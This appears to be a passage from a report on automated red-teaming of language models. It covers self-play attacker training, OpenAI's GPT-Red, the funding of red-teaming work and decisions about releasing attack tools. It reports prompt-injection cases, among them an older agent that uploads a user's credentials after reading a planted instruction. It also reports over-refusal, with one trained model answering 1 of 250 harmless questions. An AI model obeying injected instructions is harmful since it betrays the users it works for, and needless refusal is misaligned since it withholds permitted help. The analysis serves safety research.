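*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* also proves that the defender replies safely to every prompt if the game reaches equilibrium, the point where neither role can gain by changing its strategy alone. Suppose one prompt still drew an unsafe reply. The attacker could send it every time and hold the defender to the lowest score, −1. The defender could then gain by refusing everything, which would score at least 0, so the game would not be at equilibrium. "Safe" here means that the judge rates the reply as safe, and the proof does not show that training ever reaches equilibrium. It also places no limit on over-refusal, since a model that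 refuses everything counts as safe.

The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two versions of Llama 3.1. They compared self-play with training the model only as a defender, on a fixed set of attacks. In some versions they mixed in 30,000 ordinary conversations, with replies from the original model, to preserve its general quality. The results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, were:

| Training | Harmful replies to disguised harmful requests | Answers to harmless requests that look like jailbreaks | AlpacaEval (win rate against GPT-4o) | IFEval (precise instructions) | MMLU (knowledge) |
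|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% | 80.4% | 78.9% |
| Defender only | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% | 68.5% | 78.9% |
| Defender only, with ordinary conversations | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Both roles | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% | 69.1% | 78.9% |
| Both roles, without private reasoning | 30.8% | 94.8% | 37.7% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Both roles, with ordinary conversations | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% | 74.3% | 78.9% |

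The paper recommends the version in the last row, which halves the rate of harmful replies and leaves the knowledge score unchanged. Its AlpacaEval win rate is 1.2 points higher than the original model's, but its score for following precise instructions is 6 points lower.

Practice at attacking does not seem to cause that loss, because models trained only as defenders lose about as much. The private reasoning is a more likely cause. Without it, self-play lowers the IFEval score by half a point and does not lower the AlpacaEval score. The two smaller Qwen models show the same pattern, so most of the loss apparently comes from teaching the model a new way to reply.

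Llama 3.1 needed the private reasoning, however. Without it, the share of harmless but jailbreak-like requests that the model answered fell from 98.4% to 52.8%. The recommended version still answered 93.6% of them, and its rate of harmful replies to disguised requests fell from 67.5% to 21.4%. The other Llama had been modified to remove its refusals, so it had to relearn them. It over-refused more, answering 80.6% of the harmless jailbreak-like requests, down from 99.2%. Plainly worded harmless requests were less of a problem, and the ordinary Llama and all three Qwen models answered slightly more of them after training.

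The robustness carries over only partly to attackers that adapt. Against PAIR, which revises a single message after each failure, the attack success rate on the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. Against X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several messages, it fell from 76% to 66%. Self-play had included only single-message attacks. Judges other than WildGuard scored these attacks, so the model didn't just learn to satisfy WildGuard.

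These scores don't all match the losses that Bullwinkel and colleagues listed for a Self-RedTeam model, which included almost 10 points on ARC-C, a science reasoning test. The Self-RedTeam paper used the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, and reports 52.6% on ARC-C both before and after training. Bullwinkel and colleagues reported 89.9% for the untrained model, so the two teams must have run the test differently. Both found that instruction-following got worse, and neither found a gain in knowledge or reasoning.

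### Attack skill in the deployed model

In Self-RedTeam, whatever the model learns about attacking stays in the weights that a developer would ship. The paper acknowledges this and says the attacker role in particular needs safeguards. It suggests a system message telling the model to refuse requests that match the attacker's instructions, a classifier to monitor inputs and outputs, and a usage agreement that people must accept before downloading the model. The first two are not part of the weights, so anyone running their own copy could leave them out.

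Sharing weights with the target can also make the attacker more cautious. As the attacker, Llama 3.1 refused to write roughly 25% of the attacks, while each Qwen model refused about 0.1%. The researchers still preferred a single model because it needs less memory and learns from its own weaknesses.

OpenAI avoids most of this by keeping GPT-Red separate. During training, GPT-5.6 reads GPT-Red's attacks and is rewarded for finishing its task despite them, never for writing attacks, so it gets no direct training in attacking. It could still pick up some skill indirectly, because learning to recognise attacks may teach a model something about how to write them. OpenAI could check by comparing attacks written in the same harness by GPT-5.6 and by a copy trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The copy is needed as a baseline because more capable models tend to be better attackers anyway. No such test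 has been published.

### Other before-and-after results

Other studies also find little change in knowledge. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on jailbreak prompts reduced its compliance with such prompts from 46% to 7%, while its accuracy on MMLU fell by 0.09%. The training and test prompts came from a random split of one collection, so the drop in compliance is weak evidence about new kinds of attack. A multiple-choice test like MMLU is also a poor measure of over-refusal, because few of its questions sound dangerous.

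Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations instead of giving it written attacks, can greatly reduce how many harmless questions a model answers. Self-RedTeam used one version as a baseline on Llama 3.1 and tested it on 250 harmless questions that sound unsafe. The original model answered 231 and the trained model answered one, although the trained model was among the most robust in the comparison by the usual safety measures. The same method reduced the number Qwen2.5-7B answered from 237 to 138. A rival team ran these tests, and better settings might have helped, but a developer that looked only at attack success would have judged the training successful.

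The effect of this training on the target model seems to depend a great deal on what is rewarded. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) teaches a model to respond to a jailbreak with the refusal it already gives to the same request in plain words. This is meant to change how the model treats the disguise without making it stricter about the underlying request. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead rewarded answers that are as helpful as safety allows, rather than training the model to either comply or refuse. The system card reports better safety and substantially higher helpfulness than with refusal training, including in controlled experiments. Users would notice this gain, but it came from a better rule about when to help, not from practice against attacks.

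### A gain in deployability

Wallace and colleagues give an example of what robustness training changes. A user asks an agent how much an item in Apple's accounts changed between 2006 and 2007, and the material the agent reads contains an instruction, planted by GPT-Red, to steal the user's credentials. An older model, GPT-5.3-codex, correctly answers that the item rose by $0.8 billion, but also uploads the credentials. GPT-5.6 gives the same answer without uploading anything.

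The two models would score equally on a benchmark of financial questions, but a company choosing an agent would prefer the robust one, because only that model can safely be left with the credentials. Robustness training here improves deployability, the range of work people can reasonably trust a model with, without changing the model's ability to do that work.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an email agent saves its owner $0.50 per message, one message in 1,000 contains an injection, and a successful injection costs $5,000. If 30% of injections succeed, the expected loss is $1.50 per message, so the agent isn't worth using. If training on attacks cuts the success rate to 3%, the expected loss falls to $0.15, and the agent saves a net $0.35 per message even though it is no better at email.

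The owner's losses from injections have also gone up, from nothing to $0.15 a message, because the agent is now in use. The total number of successful attacks can therefore rise as models become more robust, if people respond by giving agents more access.

Measured success rates can't be used directly in such a calculation. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its own test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use. Most real attackers are weaker than GPT-Red and face additional safeguards, but they can try as often as they like. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that roughly 3.8% of stronger injections still succeed, so many would get through over hundreds or thousands of attempts. The rate also seems to be falling slowly. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports the equivalent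 of a 2.87% failure rate for OpenAI's newer model, though the test may not be the same one.

### Whether deployability counts as spillover

There is a reasonable case for calling this capability spillover. Almost every task an agent does involves reading text from strangers, so the ability to ignore the wrong instructions is useful across many tasks, which makes it a general capability by this report's definition. Much of the risk from AI also depends on what people let it do, and a model with access to a company's email and payments can do more damage than an equally capable one without it. Sales of more trusted agents then help pay for more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues conceded part of this argument, that automated red-teaming could strengthen the incentive to use AI in more autonomous roles.

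One objection to counting wider use as spillover is that safety work is meant to make wider use possible. People use a system more when it becomes safer, so every safety method that works would fail the test, and the test could no longer distinguish a better defence from a better training algorithm. A model that resists injections also can't solve harder problems than it could before. The extra use brings benefits, including all the work the agent does without incident, as well as risks.

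Robustness training can be capability-neutral and still change how much people use AI, because capability-neutrality is a narrower claim than harmlessness. But any part of the training that improves ordinary work with no attacker present, such as telling a document's contents apart from the user's request, is a capability gain. Tests without attacks can measure that gain.

Training on attacks increases deployment only to the extent that poor robustness was holding it back. OpenAI released a browser agent in 2025, well before it had GPT-5.6's defences, so some companies evidently don't wait for stronger defences. The effect should be larger among cautious customers, such as banks and hospitals, that would otherwise keep an agent away from their records.

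## Deciding what to build and fund

A laboratory team or grant-maker with a limited budget has to decide which parts of a red-teaming pipeline to fund. Each part has some safety value, some chance of also advancing general capabilities, and some chance that another team will build it anyway. A laboratory team can find out what its colleagues already use, but they may get access to whatever it builds immediately. A grant-maker has to guess what companies already have, but can ask for changes before anyone writes code.

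Both will get conflicting advice, because people who work on AI safety disagree about how much spillover matters.

### How much weight spillover deserves

Hendrycks and Mazeika want safety researchers to improve safety relative to general capabilities, which they think have mixed effects on safety. This is a form of differential development, the idea that people can influence which parts of a technology come first even if nobody can stop the technology itself. They cite a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom for this idea.

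They recommend choosing narrow goals. Making a model more truthful, for example, can mean making it more accurate, more honest or better calibrated (so that its confidence matches how often it is right). Accuracy is a general capability, so they recommend working on honesty and calibration. They are also wary of training on people's preferences across general tasks, because "users prefer smarter models". A red-teaming team can't always narrow its goal like this. A defender rewarded only for resisting attacks, and not for finishing its task, could earn full reward by doing nothing.

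In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends safety work that also advanced capabilities. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Christiano worked on it between 2017 and 2020, mostly at OpenAI, as a step towards safer AI, and it later became a standard way to make chatbots useful. He argues that safety researchers' accidental contribution to capabilities is normally a small part of total progress, because there are few of them, they aren't trying to speed anything up, and each extra person adds less when many are already working on the same problem. His "wild guess" is that he accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

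Christiano also thinks the work's benefits outweighed this downside. Researchers learn more about how a basic method fails once somebody has made it work, and more ambitious safety proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same components. He adds that holding the method back could have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then scale it up more abruptly. But he thinks each safety project still needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He remains keen on adversarial training, among other work, and expects it to make models more useful and attract the same objections.

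One critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, and compared the chatbot's effect to about $10 billion of investment in capabilities research. The critic estimated that the world invested $200–500 billion in AI in 2023, so this would be 2–5% of the total. Christiano, who evidently wrote the reply, accepted that an increase of this size was plausible, but estimated that releasing ChatGPT had sped up progress by only one to four weeks. The critic thought this money would do three to five times as much to hasten human-level AI as average AI investment, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. By the end, the two roughly agreed on the amount of money but still disagreed about its effects.

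In the GPT-Red announcement, OpenAI argues that safety methods have to scale alongside capabilities because human red-teamers can't produce enough varied attacks to train each new model. AI agents already help to improve the next generation of models, and OpenAI wants a similar "flywheel" in which today's models make later ones safer. It uses this argument to justify giving GPT-Red as much compute as some of its largest post-training runs. It plans to add more compute and data and to improve the algorithms. Of these, better algorithms are the most likely to help capability teams, but OpenAI doesn't discuss that possibility. It mentions general capabilities only as something that robustness training might damage.

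### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement depends on how soon someone else would have built the same thing. The critic argued that Anthropic was the only other capabilities laboratory to set up its own RLHF pipeline between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it had many of the same people. Christiano replied that RLHF would have been developed eventually. He also thought that training on examples of good dialogue would have worked nearly as well, in which case RLHF made little difference to ChatGPT's success.

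OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on written examples and highly rated outputs, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning. Christiano considered the difference between them modest. Another commenter, who had tried holding conversations with text-davinci-002, found ChatGPT clearly better. Others in the thread noted that OpenAI may also have changed the training data or made other improvements, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of RLHF. The effect of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 is hard to isolate for the same reason.

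Another objection was that developing RLHF for safety achieved nothing if other people would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. The reply was that doing something sooner or differently matters even if it would have happened eventually, and that the harm has to be compared with the benefits before anyone can call the whole project harmful. The first critic also complained that people defending RLHF as harmless had said it probably wouldn't happen without them. A grant applicant can make the same mistake by claiming the full benefit of a component while excusing its capabilities spillover as inevitable.

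To avoid this, a funder can estimate both how long red-teamers would wait for a technique without the grant and how long capability teams would. Suppose a grant pays for a better way to stop attackers from exploiting their judge. If red-teamers would otherwise get it in two years and capability teams in three months, the grant brings the safety benefit forward by two years and the spillover by only three months. A component is a good candidate for funding when capability teams will soon have it anyway but nobody else is about to adapt it for safety. When the two delays are equal, the funder has to compare the size of the benefit with the size of the harm.

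The positions also differ on whether good safety work needs the latest methods. Hendrycks and Mazeika think it can usually wait for other people's advances. They also doubt the argument that a well-meaning laboratory must advance capabilities to stay ahead of less careful rivals. They argue that the laboratory may not be able to keep its lead, and that spending more on safety might reduce risk more. OpenAI's results give some support to its view that the latest methods are needed, since GPT-Red kept finding a coding agent's harder failures after GPT-5.5 had stopped making progress.

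How much safety another round of training would buy depends on how reliable the model already is. Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest counting "nines of reliability":

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

where p is the probability of success. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four, so each additional nine means a tenth as many failures. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, or 3.3 nines, and 96.23% of the indirect ones, or 1.4. For every 10,000 attacks of each kind, one more nine would prevent about 4 or 5 direct failures and about 340 indirect ones. If the two cost about the same and the failures do similar harm, a funder would get much more from work on indirect injections.

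Better measurement won't settle the whole dispute. Christiano says that keeping AI unhelpful to slow its progress is like opposing improvements to the tax code to keep taxes painful and unpopular. His critic saw the investment that a more useful product attracts as a downside. Agents that resist prompt injections will also attract investment, and two reviewers could agree on how much but disagree about whether to count it against the grant.

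The published record on red-teaming so far fits Christiano's general expectation, since safety researchers took most of the general methods from capability research and few appear to have moved back. The record is less informative about GPT-Red, the largest project, because OpenAI keeps the training software private.

### What funders ask for

Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran one of the largest calls for technical safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) set aside roughly $40 million over five months, with typical grants of $50,000 to $5 million and a main deadline of 15 April 2025. One of its five topic groups, adversarial machine learning, consists of exercises in which a red team looks for cases where an AI system breaks its safety rules.

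Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to 21 research areas, gives the detailed criteria. Jailbreaks are among the favoured topics, but applicants have to look for "competent" violations, in which the model pursues a forbidden goal effectively, rather than cases where it merely gets confused. The funder expects incompetent failures to disappear as developers make models more capable. This requirement resembles the correlation test because it directs money away from problems that general progress would solve by itself.

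Several of the funder's preferences count against a typical automated red-teaming project. The funder cares more about inputs that trigger bad behaviour by accident than about deliberate attacks. It prefers work on rules that developers have trained into a model to work on rules that appear in the prompt, so the PIN task would be a weak fit. In its research area on models that fool their human raters, projects are ineligible if they only show that a learned reward model can be exploited.

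Open Philanthropy also favours alternatives to adversarial training, which it says "generalizes poorly and degrades general capabilities" when applied to language models. It especially favours methods that don't need to search for attack texts, because a thorough search may eventually become infeasible. Later results partly support these criticisms of adversarial training. Self-RedTeam lost some ability to follow precise instructions, though not knowledge, and its robustness only partly extended to attacks spread over several messages.

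The guide has no general criterion for capability spillover or open release. The closest it comes is a version of the counterfactual test for proposals on training small models to do more of their reasoning in readable text. These proposals must go further than commercial researchers already have an incentive to go. Where the guide mentions general capabilities in connection with robustness, the concern is losing them. A reviewer using the guide to assess a reinforcement-learning loop would therefore have to add a question about spillover.

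Coefficient Giving's staff may consider factors that a public call doesn't list. MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, a page from a training programme for safety researchers, describes placements in which participants help the funder assess possible projects by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend the same three criteria. Neglectedness covers whether other people are doing the safety work, but not the other half of the counterfactual question, which is how soon capability teams would have the method anyway.

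Britain's main programme for this kind of research is the Alignment Project, which began with over £15 million (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By 20 February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). The first round supported 60 projects in eight countries, and applicants could typically ask for £50,000 to £1 million. The backers also include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*), so some of the companies paying for the research could also use its results in their own products.

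A project is in scope if it addresses one of two questions in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security, even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try to take such actions. Neither question mentions spillover or open release. The institute's separate Challenge Fund is more relevant to attacks by outsiders. According to the UK government, it is a £5 million programme with grants of up to £200,000. Business Wales' *Challenge Fund* lists the fund's four areas as safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, and mentions bad actors who try to bypass safeguards.

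Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, set a deadline of 17 May 2026 for a call that offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in another, for projects lasting one to three years. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* says the research should improve the understanding, prediction and control of risks from frontier AI so that people can deploy these systems with confidence. Wider deployment is therefore part of the purpose, and an applicant could present making agents safe enough for a bank to use as a success, though a reviewer worried about commercial incentives might see it as a drawback.

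The AI Safety Fund (AISF), which the industry's Frontier Model Forum helped to create, has run calls for proposals on specific risks. For cybersecurity, it offered $350,000 to $600,000 each to an initial 8 to 10 projects, for a total of $2.8 million to $6 million. Projects had to focus on frontier models and finish within a year, so a project that tested an attacker only on small public models would not qualify. AISF's draft terms for a biosecurity call (2024) discuss adversarial robustness in connection with unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. According to the draft, users can often recover that knowledge through adversarial prompts or further training.

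### Assessing an invented proposal

The following proposal and all its figures are invented. A university group asks for $500,000 over a year to build an automated red-teaming pipeline for email agents. The group promises to deliver training code, the weights of a trained attacker, a diversity reward, a judge and an archive of successful attacks. The reviewer applies the substitution, measurement, counterfactual and correlation tests to each deliverable. The third column below combines the two tests that require experiments.

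| Deliverable and cost | If the goal became mathematics | What to measure | What capability teams have | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training code, $180,000 | Only the reward would change | Stability and cost on attack tasks only | The basic loop, but perhaps not a planned speed-up | Change |
| Attacker weights, $120,000 | The model would need retraining | Attack success and general benchmarks, against control copies | The public base model | Fund, restrict access |
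| Diversity reward, $60,000 | The formula would stay, but not the measure of similarity | Distinct attacks found at the same success rate | Similar bonuses | Fund |
| Judge, $90,000 | The rubric would change, but a defence against reward hacking would stay | Agreement with people on replies it flags as harmful | Projects on the same problem | Fund, with more money |
| Archive, $50,000 | The attacks would be useless, but the office tasks would not | A defender trained with the attacks and one without | Plenty of office tasks | Fund, restrict new attacks |

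The training code causes the most difficulty. The group wants $40,000 to set up an existing open-source loop, $100,000 to develop a method that would halve the computing time of any joint training run, and $40,000 for computing. Without the new method, computing would cost $80,000. The speed-up would save the project $40,000 but cost $100,000 to develop, so it makes sense only if other people use it later. Some would be red-teamers, but the method would work just as well for training models to reason or write code, and far more teams do that. The reviewer asks the group to drop the speed-up and pay for the extra computing, which reduces this part of the budget to $120,000.

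The reviewer doesn't ask for a trial of the loop on mathematics, which would be capability research paid for out of a safety grant.

The group plans to build the attacker from a public model with 8 billion parameters and promises that its attacks will succeed in 80% of scenarios. A newer base model might come close to that rate without any attack training, so the grant fixes the base model and requires a comparison with the same model without attack training, in the same harness. The group must also compare the attacker's scores on general benchmarks with those of a copy trained for as long on ordinary tasks. The reviewer expects no gain, but nobody seems to have published this test for a dedicated attacker, and it would cost only a few thousand dollars at this scale. The reason to restrict access to the weights is the risk of misuse, which would apply even if the attacker were worse at mathematics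 than its base model.

The diversity reward needs few changes. The group would give a novelty bonus only to successful attacks and measure novelty with embeddings suited to short emails. Capability teams already know the general idea, and the embeddings probably wouldn't help them with long chains of reasoning. The reviewer also requires the group to consult the funder if it finds a way to keep training varied without reducing success or using more compute, because reasoning researchers could use that immediately.

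The reviewer knowingly accepts some spillover from work on the judge. The group proposes both a rubric for harmful email actions and a new way to stop models from exploiting rubric judges. The new method is general-purpose and could improve training on medical questions as easily as it improves red-teaming. The reviewer accepts this because everything else in the project depends on the judge. If it passes too many failed attacks, the attacker will learn to fool it and the archive will fill up with false alarms. Several capability teams are working on the same weakness, so the reviewer guesses that they would have an equivalent method within months. The grant adds $45,000 to the judge's budget, mainly to pay people to check the attacks it passes.

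The archive contains office tasks, attacks and verdicts. The group had planned to write new office tasks, which might be useful for training ordinary agents. The reviewer asks the group to take these tasks from public collections instead and add only the attacks, goals and checks. The remaining $15,000 goes to the control copies of the attacker and defender, which brings the revised total back to $500,000.

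A reviewer who followed Hendrycks and Mazeika's more cautious advice might also remove the defence against reward hacking and pay only for the rubric and the human checks. One who shared Christiano's view might have kept the speed-up, reasoning that a university group is unlikely to beat the engineers at large laboratories and that cheaper training would let more academics do safety research. The reviewer here could also change the decision if the group showed that a laboratory already had a faster loop. The spillover argument against the speed-up would then mostly no longer apply, though the speed-up would still cost the project more than it saved.

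If a team inside that laboratory made the same proposal, it could borrow the faster loop from its colleagues and spend the $100,000 on the judge.

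## Deciding what to release

The reviewer of the invented grant funded all five deliverables but restricted access to two of them, the attacker's weights and the newest attacks. A team can divide its pipeline more finely, publishing a method without the code, the code without the trained model, or a warning that an attack exists without its text. If the team is unsure, it usually makes sense to wait, because it can publish later but can't recall a file that other people have copied. However, other developers may need the same tools in the meantime to protect their own models.

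### Seven separate choices

| Item | Main benefit of openness | Capability spillover | Misuse risk | Options between open and closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea or method | Others can check it and build on it | Low if borrowed, higher if it makes training cheaper or more stable | Usually low | Publish the attack-specific part only |
| Training code | Small teams save months of engineering | Depends on what the team added to public code | Moderate | Publish an add-on to an existing public library |
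| Attacker weights | Developers and auditors can test without training their own | Mostly that of the base model | High | Hosted access, or a weaker version first |
| Judge | Results become comparable | Low, except for a new defence against reward hacking | Low to moderate | Publish one judge and keep another for testing |
| Environments | Realistic tests for everyone | Could be high if they contain good agent tasks | Low without attacks | Publish goals and checks without the tasks |
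| Failure archive | Training data and research | Low | High while the attacks are new | Give each developer the attacks on its own models |
| One working attack | The affected developer can fix the problem | Negligible | High until then | Tell the developer first, then publish a general description |

A public judge helps teams compare results, but it also lets them train against it. Mazeika and colleagues found that several earlier papers had reported success on the same measure their attacks were optimised for, which can greatly inflate the results. They recommend testing with a separate judge. HarmBench's rules also forbid researchers to tune attacks or defences on its 410 test behaviours, but the list is public, so compliance depends on researchers' honesty.

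Developers have already used several of the options in the last column for ordinary language models. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to write convincing misinformation. It released a version with 124 million parameters first and larger ones over the next six months, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*. A red team could likewise release a small attacker model and see how people use it before deciding whether to release a larger one. The delay is only useful if somebody looks for misuse during it.

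OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 through an API, so customers could send requests to the model while it stayed on the company's computers. In comments to a US government agency on open model weights, OpenAI said that selling access would help pay for its research and that it could respond to misuse more easily. If an automated attacker were offered through an API, its owner could also check that customers attacked only their own systems. ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use* describes a narrower plan, a trusted-partner system that gives only known groups access to OpenAI's latest models for security work.

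Delay is most useful for individual attacks, because it gives developers time to fix their systems. Suppose an attack works on 100 products and developers fix half of the vulnerable ones each month. After three months, 12 or 13 would still be vulnerable. Delaying the release of a new training method by three months postpones any spillover by three months, and prevents it only if capability teams discover the method themselves in that time.

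### What OpenAI released with GPT-Red

OpenAI published GPT-Red's method but not the model. The paper by Wallace and colleagues describes the training procedure, the limits on what the attacker may edit, the conversion of ordinary tasks into environments and the reward design. It doesn't announce a release of the training code, the environments or the full archive of attacks. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI has no plans to release the model.

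Eight of the paper's sample attacks, which Wallace and colleagues describe as random examples, appear next to responses from an older model and GPT-5.6. Their goals include stealing company data, redirecting payments and installing malicious software. For a jailbreak about a chemical weapon, the paper prints the attack but hides the target's reply because the reply is harmful.

OpenAI published these samples about a week after it released GPT-5.6, which it had already trained on GPT-Red's attacks. Customers could therefore switch to a more resistant model, but some of the samples had worked on GPT-5.5, which was OpenAI's best model until shortly before publication. Wallace and colleagues say that one family of GPT-Red's attacks works reliably on a wide range of models. Neither the paper nor the announcement mentions warning other developers about those attacks.

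Keeping that family of attacks secret might not have protected anyone for long. MIT Technology Review reports that an unconnected team developed a very similar attack around the same time, as part of a winning entry in a competition that OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI claims that GPT-Red found its version before the other team first wrote about theirs, and OpenAI has updated the paper to acknowledge their work. The counterfactual test is as useful here as it is for spillover. If outsiders are about to find an attack anyway, there is little to gain from keeping it secret, and warning other developers early could be more useful.

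OpenAI disclosed the vending machine's weaknesses before they were fixed. Its announcement of GPT-Red outlined the attack and said that new safeguards were "actively being tested". The possible losses were small because the attack changed prices and orders on a machine in OpenAI's own office. For a bank's email agent, it would make more sense to delay disclosure until the safeguards worked.

A full archive would be more dangerous than these samples. MIT Technology Review reports that, among some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, more than 90% worked on GPT-5 and fewer than 23% worked on GPT-5.6. If the GPT-5.6 figure is close to 23%, a leaked file of those attacks would still be useful against a model trained to resist GPT-Red.

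### The argument from compute

Publishing the method while withholding the model makes sense only if readers can't easily rebuild the model. Choquette-Choo told MIT Technology Review that training a "super-attacker" from the idea is "not a trivial thing". The researchers had worked on GPT-Red for more than a year with OpenAI's computing resources, and the company is confident that GPT-Red is stronger than any copy someone might make.

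Teams with far fewer resources can still build effective attackers from small models. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one machine with four A100 chips, and their 14-billion-parameter attacker got harmful replies from GPT-4.1 on 91% of HarmBench behaviours. Their paper also gives the training settings and explains how the judge scores each reply, so another team could follow the method. For comparison, they tested two versions of SEMA, another group's attacker, using model files which that group had provided. The 3-billion-parameter version succeeded on 80.5% of the behaviours, and the 14-billion-parameter version on 84.5%.

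These results don't disprove OpenAI's claim. The targets and tasks were much easier, since GPT-4.1 is an older model and the attackers only had to get harmful text out of a chatbot. GPT-Red mostly attacks agents by planting instructions in the material they read, and its best-known result was against GPT-5.1. A small attacker might fail at almost everything GPT-Red can do.

A fairer test would run the small attackers on the public scenarios from the 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target and as many tries as GPT-Red had. A 5% success rate would make OpenAI's argument look strong, while 60% would mean that withholding GPT-Red protects much less than the company suggests. No published study appears to have made this comparison.

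Even if GPT-Red is far ahead, a criminal only needs an attacker model that can break into their target. Many companies run older or cheaper models that haven't been trained against a strong attacker. Building one will also get easier as chips become cheaper and public base models improve. A copycat now knows that self-play works at large scale, so the project is less risky for them than it was for OpenAI.

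But an attacker needs a target to practise on as well as compute. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attacker against OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and a provider can suspend an account that sends thousands of harmful requests. Someone could avoid this by practising on open-weight models, but the attacks would then have to transfer to the real target. Attacks often transfer among small models but may not transfer to a well-defended one.

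The argument from compute also applies only to misuse. The companies that can afford to repeat GPT-Red's training are mostly those that build the most capable models, and they are unlikely to use it for crime. But if the method also helps train two large models together on ordinary tasks, they are the best placed to use it. Keeping the weights private doesn't prevent this kind of spillover. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private too, yet the model's release probably sped up similar projects elsewhere by attracting attention and revealing technical insights.

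### Open tools and datasets

Many red-teaming tools are fully open. NVIDIA's garak has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including in commercial products. As Padmakumar and colleagues point out, it contains many prompts known to work as attacks, so it is in effect also a public archive of attacks. The misuse risk is lower than for a new archive because attackers and defenders already know these attacks.

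Padmakumar and colleagues published the goals, prompt templates, reward values and several complete examples for the attacker they trained at NVIDIA. They blacked out parts of the code in an example where the target writes malware. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge dual-use risks but conclude that, on balance, access to red-teaming tools helps developers make their systems less vulnerable. They don't discuss there whether the method could make models more capable.

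Microsoft released PyRIT, which is mainly a harness, as an open framework so that security professionals and engineers could look for risks in generative AI. Microsoft (2025) has since built it into a red-teaming agent for its Foundry platform, so the company also has a commercial interest in the tool. Britain's AI Security Institute has also put Inspect, its framework for evaluating language models, on GitHub.

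The uses of a published harness are hard to foresee. Bullwinkel and colleagues used PyRIT, a tool for testing models, to run the conversations in which they trained stronger attackers. Someone could use it the same way in a capability project, for example to run conversations between a tutor model and a student model. The spillover is probably negligible, because many agent frameworks can already do this.

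Bullwinkel and colleagues released no new datasets. They removed parts of their successful attacks to avoid spreading harmful content while still showing how the models behaved. Their ethics statement, like NVIDIA's, treats dual use as a question of misuse.

Mazeika and colleagues released HarmBench hoping that researchers would develop stronger attacks and defences together. They made sure that complying with a significant portion of its behaviours would be dangerous, meaning that a model would give more help than a search engine. The list contains requests without answers, so publishing it reveals what developers worry about but not how to carry out the behaviours.

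The two datasets on prompt injection and instruction conflicts were released differently. IH-Challenge is fully public but leaves out the attacks. The organisers of the 2025 competition published only a small sample of their working attacks and shared the rest with the affected laboratories and two government institutes. They offer to run the larger benchmark on request, so outside researchers can still get a result without seeing the attacks.

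### Dreadnode and Meta

In May 2026, the security company Dreadnode published the harmful text that its attacks had elicited from Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. In the project, described in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, a person gave an AI agent goals in plain language, and the agent chose the attacks, ran them and scored the replies. It made 674 attacks covering 68 goals in about three hours, with a reported success rate of 85%. That rate may be unreliable because the same model, Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5, served as both attacker and judge.

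The paper printed model replies word for word, including steps for chemical synthesis and shellcode loaders, which are programs that run malicious code. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, one of its authors and a co-creator of PyRIT, told Help Net Security that he had not coordinated with Meta before publishing. He said the work was "intended primarily for awareness and research demonstration". He had not checked whether later versions of Llama Scout resist the same attacks.

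Dheekonda argues that the attack techniques were already public and that the larger risk is that defenders won't test their systems before real attackers do. This is a reasonable defence of publishing the agent's method and success rates. He acknowledges as a drawback that the agent can do work that used to require someone who could write scripts.

The argument is weaker for the replies themselves. A company deciding whether to use Llama Scout needs to know which kinds of attack work and how often, not the synthesis steps. Complete replies do let other researchers check the judge, which is useful because judges often make mistakes. Dreadnode could have sent the complete replies to Meta and a few reviewers and printed edited versions, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did with their attacks.

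Telling Meta first would have solved only part of the problem. Meta could have improved later versions of Llama Scout and warned companies that host the model, but it can't change the copies people have already downloaded. And if the synthesis steps are accurate, they are dangerous no matter which model wrote them or whether Meta has fixed it. Dreadnode could have chosen a safer option in two separate decisions: whether to notify Meta and whether to print the output.

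### Reasons for withholding

| Case | Released | Restricted or removed | Stated reason for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red | Method and sample attacks | The model, and one harmful reply | Keeping malicious capabilities from adversaries |
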